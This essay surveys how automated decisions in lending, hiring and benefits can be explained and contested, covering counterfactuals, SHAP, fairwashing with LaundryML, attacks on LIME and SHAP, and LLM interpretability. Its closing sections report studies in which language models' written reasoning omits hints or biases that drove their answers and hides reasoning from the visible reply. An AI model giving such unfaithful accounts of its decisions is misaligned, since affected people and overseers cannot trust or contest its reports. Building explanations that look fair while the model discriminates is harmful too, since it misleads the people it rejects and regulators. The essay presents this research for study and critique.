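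Robbins argues that other outputs can't be verified. For example, nobody can confirm that software has chosen the best candidate for a job, because someone it rejected might have done better. Disputes about such outputs are really about the criteria. He thinks post-hoc explanations don't help here either, and compares them to asking an outside committee to guess how a hiring committee made its choice without speaking to its members.

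He puts loan decisions in this second group, although they have something in common with the first. A bank eventually learns which of its borrowers repaid, but not whether the people it refused would have. It therefore has only part of the evidence it needs to show that its refusals are accurate, and applicants can fairly ask what it has done about the missing part.

Accuracy can mislead in medicine too. The pneumonia model might well have scored highly on past records from the same hospitals, because asthma patients there survived more often. Someone had to read the model to notice that the result was absurd. London's argument is strongest when an independent test soon follows each prediction, as with the biopsy. It is much weaker for a score that changes how people are treated and so affects the outcome it was supposed to predict.

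### Reasons that only sound good

A justification can also be insincere. This problem is easiest to see in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026), which proposes that banks replace technical explanations of credit scores with "justifiable AI". The paper relies on a philosophical distinction between how someone reaches a conclusion and the reasons that support it. People expect a judge to set out the facts, the law and an argument that connects them, not a record of her brain activity. Similarly, a Polish court that consults an expert cannot justify its ruling merely by saying that the expert has decided.

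Górski thinks a bank should treat a credit score like the expert's opinion. It would tell the applicant which kinds of data it used, why they were relevant, how the score affected the decision, and which law and contract terms applied. The applicant in the earlier example might learn why the bank thinks a savings balance predicts repayment and how the loan officer interpreted her score. That would give her more to dispute than "balance −0.14". Górski cites research, some of it his own, in which lawyers struggled to understand technical explanations, but he does not test whether applicants do better with justifications.

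The comparison with judges raises a problem because, as Górski notes, legal realists have long observed that a judge's published reasons may differ from the intuition or bias behind her decision. A bank could likewise refuse someone because its model penalises her neighbourhood, then send her a letter giving her savings as the reason. Górski suggests that large language models could write the justifications. He recognises that they can present falsehoods convincingly, and plans to support them with logical rules that express expert knowledge. Without effective checks, a bank could produce a plausible defence of any decision at almost no cost.

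Pamuk expects public officials to choose arguments likely to persuade their audience, so they face the same temptation. Persuasion is normal in politics, but an audience can agree to something false. Explanations are still needed alongside justifications, because nobody could catch the bank in the example without knowing what its model actually used. An investigator would also want documents that the bank wrote before the dispute began.

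Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, propose a way to ensure that such documents exist. They start from English administrative law, in which courts review how public bodies make decisions and treat each decision as a process that begins well before anyone decides and continues through its effects. They would apply the same broad view to automated decisions in companies, but without imposing public-sector legal standards. An organisation would keep records of how it commissioned the system, chose the training data and tested the model, as well as of individual decisions and any later investigation. A regulator could then compare the bank's letter with the log of that application, or a claim that the model is fair with test results from the time.

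Much of this information is missing because nobody thought to record it. Cobbe and colleagues call this "unwitting opacity" and suspect that the focus on models makes it worse. They don't want organisations to record everything, because that would threaten people's privacy and could make the important records hard to find. But incomplete records may lead people to look for the fault in the wrong place. The aim is to give each of Bovens's forums the records it can use, and a court will need different ones from a technical auditor.

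An organisation can also falsify its records, although falsifying years of entries by different people is harder than writing one misleading letter. A more basic problem is that good records help only if someone has the authority to open them. Cobbe and colleagues mention an Australian who could not find out how an automated system had calculated rental subsidies, because the system belonged to another company and intellectual property law protected it.

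### The person a good system wrongs

Even if Allegheny County could show that its tool finds more children in danger and leads to fewer needless investigations, those results would not resolve the complaint of a mother the county investigated because of a mistaken identity in a database.

Like Pamuk, *Transparency as design publicity* criticises counterfactuals for taking the model's standards for granted, and it favours explanations that help the public judge whether using an algorithm is justifiable. It applies John Rawls's idea of procedural justice. If a model pursues justifiable goals to a justifiable degree and an organisation uses it consistently, all the resulting decisions are justified, including those based on incorrect predictions. This seems to leave a person subject to an incorrect prediction with few grounds for objecting to the decision.

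This is reasonable for mistakes that nobody could have avoided. Every lender will refuse some people who would have repaid, and this does not necessarily wrong them. But the mother's case involves false information about her that the county could have corrected. Rawls's idea does not excuse the county's failure to correct it.

Other scholars apply the standard to each decision. Muralidharan and Savulescu call an algorithm justifiable if it can help people understand why its decision is correct. Kolarova and Schmude (2025), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, argue that people affected by a decision need to know its rationale as well as how the system works in order to contest it. Pamuk says she departs from Vredenburgh over this focus on individuals. The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because people can contest a decision in two ways.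 They can reject the standard behind it, or accept the standard and argue that the decision fails to meet it. A public hearing suits the first kind of challenge, but the mother needs to make the second, which requires her own file.

Henin and Le Métayer treat justifiability and contestability together, and an institution could plan for challenges both to the whole system and to single decisions. Alfrink describes contestable AI as open to human intervention throughout its life, during design as well as after a decision. Cobbe and colleagues intend their records to support reviews of single decisions and of the whole process. Allegheny County could hold a public hearing on the tool's goals and still owe the mother a meeting with an official who can read and correct her file.

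## Do explanations describe the model correctly?

People who want to contest a decision, plan around it or judge the system behind it need explanations that are true of the model. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects what produced the output. Some explanations plainly fail this test. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a bank that cites an applicant's employment stability although its model does not use it. Much recent research concerns a less obvious problem, where an explanation can be accurate and still support almost none of the conclusions people draw from it.

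### What the applicant takes for granted

Günther and colleagues introduce their explanation cards with the loan example, in which the bank told the 32-year-old applicant to raise her balance from $4,000 to $14,000. She plans to raise her income from $50,000 to $55,000, which would let her save $5,000 a year and apply again at 34.

The bank's statement is about an imaginary person who is 32, earns $50,000 and has exactly $14,000. The person who applies in two years will be 34, earn $55,000 and perhaps have a little more than $14,000. The applicant assumes that the model will treat these two people alike.

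One is monotonicity, which here means that extra money never turns an acceptance into a rejection. Let f be the model's score, t the cut-off for acceptance and eⱼ a one-unit step in feature j. The model is monotonic in feature j over a set of accepted records if f(x + λeⱼ) ≥ t for every record x in the set and every λ ≥ 0. The other is stability. A counterfactual x′ is stable if there are lower limits l and upper limits u around it such that f(x) ≥ t for every record x between them. For her plan to work, the range between those limits has to include an age of 34 and an income of $55,000.

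She may also assume that the advice would work for a friend in a similar position. Günther and colleagues call this stability around the input. This holds if the model refuses everyone in some region around her record x₀ but would accept each of them after the same change, so that f(x) < t ≤ f(x + (x′ − x₀)).

A simple model can easily have these properties. Günther and colleagues used Californian census records to predict whether people have high incomes, comparing a decision tree with a random forest, a popular method that combines the votes of many trees. The forest's boundary between the two predictions was so jagged that a counterfactual lay in a tiny patch of favourable predictions. Working more hours than the counterfactual specified brought back the unfavourable prediction. If the bank's model had a boundary like this, the applicant could save $15,000 and still be refused, even though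 the bank's original statement was correct.

A bank might avoid such an erratic model, but the applicant has no way of knowing whether it did. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, list further assumptions that people easily overlook. The recommended change has to correspond to an action a person can take. The provider has to be able to compare changes in different features, such as income and age, using only how they vary in the training data. The features also have to matter only for the decision at hand, but changing jobs to get a loan also affects other parts of a person's life.

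People can misread SHAP scores in similar ways. Günther and colleagues imagine a doctor whose software predicts heart disease and gives a 43-year-old patient's age a score of −0.22. On a chart of many patients, the scores for age rise as patients get older, so the doctor concludes that the same patient would have a higher predicted risk at 53. But in one of the models they trained, the scores for age rose with age while the patient's predicted risk fell. This can happen because changing a patient's age can also change the SHAP scores of all the other features, which the chart doesn't show.

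The doctor's reading is reliable if the model is additive, meaning it is a sum of separate functions of each feature. Few models are additive everywhere, but some are nearly additive among similar patients.

### When an explanation rules anything out

In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) ask what a recipient can learn from an explanation that she could not learn from the decision alone. They start with F, the set of models she thinks the bank might be using. The decision rules out every model that would have decided differently in her case, leaving F_predict. The explanation then rules out every model that would have produced a different explanation, leaving F_explain.

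Ruling out a few models is not enough, because the remaining ones might still allow every possible pattern of results for other people. They therefore draw a random sample S of records and compare the results that each set of models could produce on it. An explanation is informative if

Pr(F_explain on S ⊊ F_predict on S) > 0

There must be some chance of drawing a sample on which the explanation rules out a pattern of results that was possible before. This requirement is easy to meet, since an explanation can do so by specifying how the model behaves in a tiny region around one person. A bank that explained a refusal by repeating the applicant's score would not meet it, even though the statement would be perfectly faithful.

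Common methods also fail if the model can be arbitrarily complex. The table lists the main results for tabular data, such as loan records.

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model may be | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual from an ordinary search | A tree of any depth, or any continuous function | The recipient knows a limit on the tree's depth |
| Counterfactual that is certainly the closest | None of the classes studied | The model is any tree or continuous function |
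| SHAP | A tree of any depth | The recipient knows a limit on the tree's depth |
| Gradient, the effect of a tiny change in each input | Any differentiable function | The gradient is bounded and can change only at a limited rate |
| Anchor, a rule that gives the same result for most people it covers | A tree of any depth | The rule holds without exception, or the recipient knows a limit on the tree's depth |

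The proofs mostly rely on the idea that a sufficiently complex model can match the explanation at one point and do anything elsewhere. For instance, the SHAP scores for one applicant depend on the model's average output and on its outputs for records that share at least one value with hers. A very deep tree can give any results for a sample of other people without changing her scores, by isolating each of them in a region so small that it contains no records that share a value with hers.

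The second row does not solve the problem. Wachter and colleagues originally wanted the closest possible counterfactual, but the programs people use in practice search for a close record without proving that nothing closer exists. Even a proof would not give the applicant the information she needs for her plan. It would show that the model refuses everyone closer to her present record than the suggested one, not that it accepts people near $14,000.

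The negative results for complex models hold for any finite number of explanations, provided that any anchors do not overlap. Under that condition, a thousand refused applicants could compare their letters and still not rule out an erratic model. The results also hold when the provider is honest, and better wording or layout cannot supply the missing information.

The results only cover conclusions that are certain, though. An applicant who thinks that banks probably use fairly smooth models might reasonably learn something from her counterfactual, but Günther and colleagues leave reasoning about probabilities to future work. They accept that uninformative explanations can be useful for exploring data or finding bugs, where an occasional wrong conclusion does little harm. For a loan refusal, their results imply that the bank has to use a model of limited complexity or show that the explanation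 is stable. It also has to tell the applicant, because she can't use a limit she doesn't know about to rule anything out.

### Advice that points in two directions

People reasonably want an explanation to tell a refused applicant how to succeed, if she can, and to give similar applicants similar instructions. In *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) prove that no attribution method can always do both.

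They treat an explanation as an arrow φ(x) that starts at the applicant's record x. A method is recourse sensitive if, whenever she can reach a satisfactory result by changing her record by at most a distance δ, the arrow points towards one such result. It is robust if the arrow changes continuously, without jumps, as x changes. They show that, under mild conditions, for any measure of what users want that depends only on the model's outputs, there is a continuous model for which no method has both properties. The result covers counterfactuals as well as feature attributions, because the difference between the suggested record and the actual one is also an arrow.

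The simple model f(x) = x² shows the conflict. Suppose a person wants to raise her score and can move only a short distance. If x is well below zero, she has to move left. If it is well above zero, she has to move right, and near zero either direction works. An arrow that changes continuously with x and points left at one end and right at the other must have zero length somewhere in between. A person at that point gets no advice, even though she could have succeeded by moving either way.

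A loan model can have the same shape. Suppose a bank accepts requests for less than $5,000, and also requests for more than $15,000 because it secures those against property. The smallest change that would get a $9,900 request accepted is to borrow less, but for a $10,100 request it is to borrow more.

Fokkema and colleagues expect this kind of problem in most non-trivial models, including decision trees and neural networks. The conflict does not arise if the accepted records form a convex region, meaning that a straight line between any two accepted records passes only through accepted ones. Each refused applicant then has a single closest accepted record. In other cases, they would prioritize recourse over robustness and suggest giving people several options instead of one, as Wachter and colleagues also recommended.

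The theorem makes explanations harder to use as evidence. If two nearly identical applicants receive opposite advice, an investigator might suspect the bank of treating them arbitrarily, but the cause may only be the shape of the model's boundary. Investigators would need to see the other options the bank could have given each applicant.

### Advice that fails once people follow it

Even if the bank's model is simple and its advice is stable, the applicant could follow the advice and be rejected, because the bank may have retrained the model on new data, including data about people who followed the same advice. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) studies when advice still works after people act on it and the model is retrained. It calls a method performatively valid if the retrained model still accepts everyone whom the original model would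 have accepted after following the advice, however large a share of the new data comes from people who followed it.

Their main example is a company that selects software engineers for interviews. Its model has learned that good candidates often have a master's degree or are very active on GitHub, a site where programmers publish code. A rejected candidate could study for the degree or install a program that posts trivial changes to GitHub every day. If many people choose the program, GitHub activity stops indicating skill, and the retrained model no longer uses it. Everyone who chose the program then faces rejection again.

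A degree helps make someone qualified, while GitHub activity is normally a result of being qualified. König and colleagues prove that, if there are no hidden common causes, advice can become invalid in only two ways. Either people are advised to change an effect of being qualified, such as GitHub activity, or they are advised to change only causes, but the model or the advice itself depends on such effects.

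A constructed case illustrates the second possibility, which is less obvious. In this case, 55% of people with a degree are qualified, so the model accepts everyone with a degree. It also accepts people without one if they are active on GitHub. The people it rejects have neither a degree nor GitHub activity, and most of them lack the independence the job requires. If they all obtain degrees, only about 18% of them will be qualified. Once they make up a fifth of the training data, the retrained model rejects everyone with a degree, including people who had one from the start.

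König and colleagues tested three kinds of advice on five artificial datasets and on a model that predicts college students' first-year grades. The first was ordinary counterfactuals. The second, causal recourse, accounts for how changing one feature affects others but still aims only at a more favorable prediction. The third, improvement-focused recourse, recommends the easiest change that would probably make the person qualified.

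In the college setting, people who had followed either of the first two kinds of advice saw their acceptance rate fall by nearly 80% after the model was retrained. With improvement-focused recourse, acceptance rates did not change in any of the six settings.

The size of that fall depends on how the researchers set up the test. They made effects easier to change than causes, so the first two methods recommended changing effects. A third of the data for the retrained model came from people who had followed the advice, which is probably more than most banks would see. The experiment therefore shows how badly ordinary counterfactuals can fail, but it doesn't measure how often they do. Improvement-focused recourse also requires knowledge of what causes what, which organisations seldom have in full.

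A bank balance is a difficult case because it can be both a cause and an effect. Someone who saves $10,000 over two years may have become better able to repay a loan, while someone who borrows it from a relative for a week has not. If many applicants borrow the money, the bank has a good reason to rely less on balances, which will hurt the applicant who really saved. The contractual promise suggested by Wachter and colleagues would protect her, at some cost to the bank.

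### A provider with an interest in the answer

These problems can arise even when everyone behaves well. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) considers what happens when the provider of an explanation would prefer the recipient not to learn too much. In a cooperative context everyone wants the same thing, as when a company develops skin cancer software with the doctors who will use it. A refused loan is an adversarial context, because the applicant may use the explanation to show that the bank discriminated against her. The bank therefore has an incentive to give an explanation she cannot use that way.

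Bordt and colleagues argue that a complex model usually has no single true reason for a decision, so the bank can choose among many explanations without saying anything false. An outside examiner can at best check that the explanation is consistent with the decision. If she has enough access to do more, she would usually learn more by testing the decisions themselves. They conclude that anyone unwilling to give the bank this discretion should forbid black-box models for such decisions.

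They may distinguish the two contexts too sharply. A bank makes money by lending to people who will repay, so it shares the applicant's interest in correcting a wrong income figure. But their interests clearly conflict when the explanation could expose the bank to a lawsuit, which is when the applicant most needs a complete explanation.

Research on the "disagreement problem" shows how many different explanations there are to choose from. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues interviewed data scientists, 84% of whom had come across conflicting explanations in their daily work. In *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou (2023) took a refused applicant from Australian credit records and used ten counterfactual algorithms, some of them variants of one another, to find how that applicant could get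 credit. The table shows six of the results.

| Algorithm | Features it would change |
|---|---|
| SEDC | Bank account |
| DiCE | Other investments |
| CBR | Bank account, time at current address |
| NICE (sparse version) | Time at current address, job status, length of employment, savings account |
| WIT | All 14 features, including sex and age |
| GeCo | It found no counterfactual |

A provider could include any of the 14 features in this applicant's explanation by switching between algorithms. It could also keep the same algorithm and change its settings, or it could choose a method that uses random sampling and rerun it until it gives a convenient answer. Goethals and colleagues emphasise that all these explanations would still be technically correct.

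One technical response is to train models so that different explanation methods agree about them. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes letting developers control how much the methods disagree, and treats explanations as one signal among several for checking a model. This could make a developer's work less confusing, but it would give a refused applicant little protection, because the methods can agree and all be misleading.

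### How a search can leave out sex or race

Designers have good reasons for some of the most important omissions. A person cannot become younger or change her ethnic origin, so designers usually prevent a counterfactual search from altering such features. Fokkema and colleagues include this kind of restriction in their definition of recourse, and their examples include gender and age group.

The same restriction can remove evidence of discrimination. Martens and colleagues describe a woman whose bank tells her that she would have received a loan if she had earned more, been in her job ten years longer and asked for much less. The bank deliberately withholds another counterfactual, that she would have been accepted if she were a man. Wachter and colleagues could find the effect of race in their law school model only because they let the search change race.

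A bank could avoid the conflict by running two searches, one that leaves fixed characteristics unchanged to produce advice, and another that changes only those characteristics to produce evidence for the applicant or a regulator. The second search would still miss discrimination through related information, such as a postcode that largely reveals an applicant's race, so a regulator would also need to compare results across groups.

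Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan say that such explanations give decision-makers unchecked power. Whoever runs the search decides what counts as a reason, and the recipient sees only the result.

### Fairwashing

A provider can go further and build an explanation for the purpose of looking fair. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, introduced the term and demonstrated the practice with a program called LaundryML. It adapts CORELS, the program behind Rudin's short rule list. LaundryML looks for a list that imitates an unfair model, is short and appears fair, by minimising

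(1 − β) × (share of cases where the list disagrees with the model) + β × (unfairness of the list) + λ × (number of rules)

Unfairness here is the gap between two groups' rates of favourable predictions. Raising β makes the list look fairer but usually makes it a worse imitation. The program produces many candidate lists, and the company picks the most convenient one.

Aïvodji and colleagues first imagined a group of people who sue a company and demand one explanation that covers them all. They trained random forests to predict high incomes from American census records and reoffending from Florida criminal records. For each forest, they generated 50 lists under each of 12 settings. They kept the lists that were at most half as unfair as the forest and chose the one that agreed with it most often.

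| Data | Groups compared | Gap in the forest | Gap in the rule list | Agreement with the forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census incomes | Women and men | 0.13 | 0.058 | 90.8% |
| Florida criminal records | Black and white defendants | 0.17 | 0.080 | 74.8% |

An auditing tool ranked the features by importance. In the income data, being male was the second most important feature in the forest and the least important in the rule list. In the Florida data, race fell from fifth place in the forest to thirteenth in the rule list.

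Explaining decisions one at a time was even easier, because each list has to match the forest's result for only one person. The researchers looked for explanations for 2,634 women and 285 Black defendants who had received unfavourable predictions, all in cases where the forest was noticeably unfair among similar people. With β at 0.9, they found a list for each person that matched the forest's result. For the women, these lists showed no gap between the sexes among similar people. The experiments ran on an ordinary computer with 16 gigabytes of memory.

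The group explanation is vulnerable because someone can check it against the actual decisions. The Florida list gives the wrong result for a quarter of the group it is supposed to cover, and a lawyer who made the comparison would soon notice. The lists also tended to fit slightly worse for people outside the group, so new claimants might expose the deception. But a single applicant who sees only her own explanation can make neither comparison.

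The experiment also affects how regulators should read Rudin's proposal, because a short rule list is a safeguard only if it makes the decisions. The same list can be used to deceive if a bank presents it as a description of some other model, so a regulator needs to confirm whether the bank actually makes its decisions with the list.

### Early attacks on LIME and SHAP

Around the same time, other researchers showed that a dishonest developer could manipulate explanations by changing the model instead of the explanation method. Goethals and colleagues summarise this work. In 2020, Slack and colleagues altered discriminatory models so that they kept making biased predictions while LIME and SHAP produced harmless-looking explanations. Others adjusted neural networks to hide discrimination, or made barely visible changes to images that left the output the same but transformed its explanation.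 In 2021, Slack and colleagues modified models so that small changes to people's records gave some groups an easier route to a favourable decision, while auditors saw equal treatment.

LIME and the common version of SHAP are open to such attacks because they run the model on artificial records, many of which don't resemble any real person. A record might combine one applicant's age with another's length of employment to describe a 20-year-old who has worked for 30 years. A model can behave well on impossible records and badly on real ones. The later work on informativeness includes a proof that, in the extreme case where two features are always equal, developers could give the model any SHAP scores they liked without changing its output for any real record.

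These attacks are now mainly of historical interest. They require sabotaging a model, and a bank that can choose among many correct explanations has little need to take that risk.

### Readable rules and explanation cards

An interpretable model removes most of these difficulties. If the bank publishes a short rule and actually uses it, the applicant can check whether she would qualify at 34 with $14,000. She can also see every way of qualifying instead of one the bank chose, so she does not depend on a single arrow of the kind Fokkema and colleagues study. Goethals and colleagues see no comparable risk of manipulation in such models at present. But a readable rule can still change when the bank retrains it, and it may lead more people to game the features it uses.

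Explanation cards are a compromise for banks that want to keep a more complex model. The bank gives its usual explanation and adds tested information about where that explanation holds. The table paraphrases an example that Günther and colleagues made from their decision tree for German credit.

| Part of the card | What the applicant learns |
|---|---|
| Advice | Open a savings account and put 100 Deutschmarks in it. |
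| Where the advice is certain to work | She may save more than that, but must not open a checking account. Her housing and any other loans make no difference. |
| What might undo it | Changes in other facts, such as her job or the number of people she supports. |
| Who gets the same advice | Applicants younger than 26.5 with no checking account and savings below 100 Deutschmarks. |

This is far more useful than the first line alone. The applicant learns that she should ask before she changes jobs, and she has new things to dispute, such as why a checking account should matter. On a second card, for income prediction, the advice to someone with a bachelor's degree is to get a master's and work 32 hours a week instead of 25. That advice is guaranteed only if the person does not go on to a higher degree, which a reader could not tell from the counterfactual.

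However, the guarantee is easy to misread. The researchers find it by taking the branch of the tree that contains the suggested record and listing the limits along that branch. Everyone within those limits gets a favourable result, but people outside them may get one too. The German card therefore shows only that the bank's assurance no longer applies if the applicant opens a checking account, not that the applicant would then be refused.

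For SHAP, the card shows the scores of 50 similar patients and two dotted lines. The lines enclose all the changes in prediction that the researchers found when they varied one feature, such as age, for each of these patients. The doctor can use the chart to judge roughly how age affects the prediction if the lines are close together, but not if they are far apart.

Sebastian Bordt and Ulrike von Luxburg, who co-wrote the 2022 paper on adversarial contexts, also worked on the cards. The cards do not fully answer their earlier objection, because the bank still chooses the counterfactual and writes the card. But the card commits the bank to a claim that others can test, which a SHAP score of −0.14 on its own does not. An auditor with access to the model can run it on thousands of records within the stated limits, and one refusal would prove the card wrong.

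The proposal also has practical drawbacks. Each explanation method and each use needs its own card, and Günther and colleagues have not yet tested any with users. They worked out the guarantees for counterfactuals from single decision trees, whose limits are easy to extract. Such limits are harder to find for a large forest or a neural network, and may be so narrow that the card serves mainly as a warning not to rely on the explanation. A card also describes only the current model, so it offers no protection if the bank retrains that model. Finally, a bank that reveals more about where its advice holds also reveals more about its model, a tension that Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan had already identified in earlier forms of explanation.

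### What would settle the dispute

The theorems show what can go wrong, but not how often it does in the models that lenders and employers use. Researchers could find out by measuring the stable region around each counterfactual in a large real-world sample. If most regions were wide enough for a person to age two years and get a normal pay rise without leaving them, ordinary counterfactuals would be a reasonable basis for planning, and the worst cases would matter less. If most were tiny, banks would have a strong reason to use simpler models.

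Lenders also have records that could show whether their advice works. They could count how many refused applicants followed it, reapplied and were approved under the model in use at that time. They would have to separate people who followed the advice closely from those who also changed other things. A low success rate in the first group would be strong evidence that the advice does not work.

Manipulation is harder to measure because the evidence is in the explanations a lender did not give. A regulator could require lenders to fix their explanation method and settings in advance. It could then run several other methods on the same refusals and check whether sex, race or related features appear unusually rarely in the official explanations. That would require access to the model, which the regulator would also need to test the decisions directly.

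## What the internals of language models can tell an affected person

The loan models discussed so far use a short list of inputs, such as age and income, so an explanation can at least name them. A large language model (LLM), which learns from huge amounts of text to predict the next word, has no such list. A benefits office can give it a claimant's form and covering letter and ask whether to approve the claim. Anything in those pages might affect the answer, including the claimant's spelling. Employers increasingly use LLMs to screen applicants, as Karvonen and Marks (2025) note in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*.

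Suppose the office refuses her claim on the model's recommendation. She might ask for the model's internals, meaning its weights (the numbers fixed by training) and its activations (the numbers it computed while processing her claim). She might instead ask for a researcher's reconstruction of how the model reached its recommendation, or for the reasons the model wrote.

| | Weights and activations | A researcher's reconstruction | The model's written reasons |
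|---|---|---|---|
| Who can produce it? | The provider, or anyone with a copy of the weights | Specialists with access to the internals | Anyone who can run the system, though the provider may hide part of the text |
| Who can read it? | Nobody, without further tools | Trained researchers | Almost anyone |
| What does it cover? | Weights: the model in general. Activations: one decision | One output for one text | One decision |
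| Does it survive an update? | No, the new model has different weights | No, researchers need new tools for the new model | The text does, but earlier tests of its reliability may no longer apply |

### Weights and activations

The office probably could not supply the weights. Commercial LLMs such as ChatGPT run on their providers' servers, and Ehsan and Riedl point out that outsiders cannot inspect their weights or activations. Some developers publish their models' weights, and an office that used one of these open-weight models could give the claimant a copy, but she would receive billions of unlabelled numbers.

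An expert can learn more by running a model than by reading its weights. With the same weights, instructions and file, the expert could run the claim again, remove one sentence at a time and see when the recommendation changed. This works only if someone has kept the version the office used. Otherwise, the new run shows only how a newer model treats the claim. The office would also need to record its settings, because many systems generate text partly at random.

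### Reconstructing a computation

A single neuron in a language model typically responds to many unrelated things, so researchers need better units for interpreting the model's internals. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model made by their employer, Anthropic. They trained a "replacement model" to imitate its neurons using 30 million features, of which only a few are active at a time. A feature often responds to one recognisable concept, and researchers label it by reading passages that activate it.

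They then draw an attribution graph for a single output. Its nodes are the input words, the active features and the possible next words, and its arrows show how much each node contributed to the next. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) gives the weight of an arrow from a feature s to a node t as

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where a(s) is how strongly the feature is active and w(s→t) is its influence on t in the replacement model. The researchers delete the nodes and arrows that contribute little and group similar features by hand. Finally, they suppress or swap these groups in the original model to check whether its output changes as the graph predicts.

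In their introductory example, the model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph shows features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to produce the answer. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". The graph also contains a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so even this simple answer has more than one cause.

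Lindsey and colleagues say the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. A trained researcher usually needed one to two hours to understand the overall picture, and checking it could take longer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that the work takes a few hours even for prompts of only tens of words. A benefits claim with a medical report can run to thousands of words.

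The graphs are also incomplete, even when they succeed. The replacement model does not fully reproduce the original, and nobody can interpret the differences. A claimant who suspects that her nationality counted against her could therefore learn something from a graph that shows nationality influencing the output, but very little from one that doesn't. Lindsey and colleagues similarly think there is a significant chance that their method would miss an important problem in a safety audit.

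The work has become much easier since then. Anthropic (2025) released software that draws the graphs for popular open-weight models, and Neuronpedia, which hosts a public tool for exploring them, reports that several groups have rebuilt the method. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) automated the grouping and labelling that earlier researchers did by hand. Its program recovered the state-capital steps in another model, Llama 3.1 8B, and found groups of neurons responsible for a trick that makes the model give harmful medical advice.

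In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) asked an LLM to group and name the features. This costs about five cents for a small graph and 60 cents for one with nearly 600 features. Their program found the intermediate step, such as Texas, for 97 of 100 questions like the one about Dallas.

These questions were easy and had known answers, and the model, Gemma-2-2B, was small. On arithmetic, the labels were too coarse to show what earlier researchers had found. In a more open search, Patel and colleagues labelled graphs for 1,000 snippets from Wikipedia, had another LLM pick the ten most promising, and found two of those interesting. Labelling a graph now takes far less effort, but this does not mean that researchers can now explain most outputs.

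Mistakes on realistic tasks seem harder to classify. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) examined 57 failures on standard tests of coding, mathematics and following instructions, and drew detailed graphs for 23 of them. The structure of the graphs did not separate the failures into clear types. An appeal body would want roughly that kind of classification, because it needs to know whether the model misread the claimant's form or ignored her doctor's letter.

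### Reasons the model writes itself

A claimant could read written reasons without help, unlike the other two candidates. Many LLMs write out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Some put most of this reasoning in a separate trace and show the user a shorter reply.

The reasons a language model gives for its output can be fluent but wrong about how the model produced it. When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, it described the school method of carrying the 1. But inside the model they found one path that estimated the rough size of the sum and another that worked out its last digit. Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain arithmetic from people's written explanations but had to develop its own way of doing it.

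*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) sets three conditions for a faithful chain of thought. The chain of thought must determine the answer, it must include everything in the prompt that affected the answer, and changing it must change the answer. The second condition matters most to an affected person, since they cannot dispute a factor that the chain of thought leaves out.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested whether 12 open-weight models acknowledge the hints that influence their answers. He asked each model 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with each of six hints pointing to the same wrong answer. If a model switched to that answer, he counted the hint as having influenced it. Another LLM then judged whether the model's chain of thought acknowledged relying on the hint. The chain of thought did so in 69.7% of the 10,276 switches, with rates ranging from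 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The rate also varied with the hint.

| What the hint told the model | Share of switches where the reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| A data tag lists this as the correct answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
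| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% |

Young left out the sixth hint, which only reordered the options and rarely changed an answer. The two lowest rates are the most worrying for a benefits claimant, because her file may well contain an earlier refusal or a caseworker's opinion. The exact figures depend on the judging procedure, though. A different procedure, which searched for key phrases before consulting a panel of LLMs, gave an overall rate of 82.6%.

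The affected person would also probably see only the final reply, not the hidden reasoning. By a rough keyword count, mentions of the hint appeared in the hidden reasoning in about 87.5% of cases and in the visible answer in about 28.6%. For one model, GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young describes this as suppression, but the models were told to select one answer, not to justify it, and a short reply leaves out a lot. The gap is still a good reason to preserve the hidden reasoning in case of an appeal.

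Young's results also show how quickly such figures go out of date. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 39% of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 25%. Young measured 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1. He attributes the difference to his more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible changes to the model, which he used through an online service. If a researcher cannot tell whether he tested the same model, a claimant is unlikely to be able to either. Models from the same developer also differ, so a good result for one version is weak evidence about the next.

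### What the reasons omit in loan and hiring decisions

*Biases in the Blind Spot*, by Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), tested seven LLMs on hiring, loan and university admission decisions, which are closer to a benefits claim than multiple-choice questions are. An LLM read a few applications and suggested factors that might matter. The researchers' program then produced two versions of each application, with and without the factor, and counted how often the decision flipped in each direction. They reported a hidden bias if the decision flipped significantly more often in one direction and the model's reasoning cited the factor in at most 30% of the flips.

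Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans for applicants with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often than for otherwise identical applicants. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the decisions that flipped when the religion changed. In one pair of applications with identical finances, it called the applicant's debts an insurmountable concern in one and said his creditworthiness outweighed them in the other. A refused applicant would have received a sensible explanation about debt and had no reason to ask about religion.

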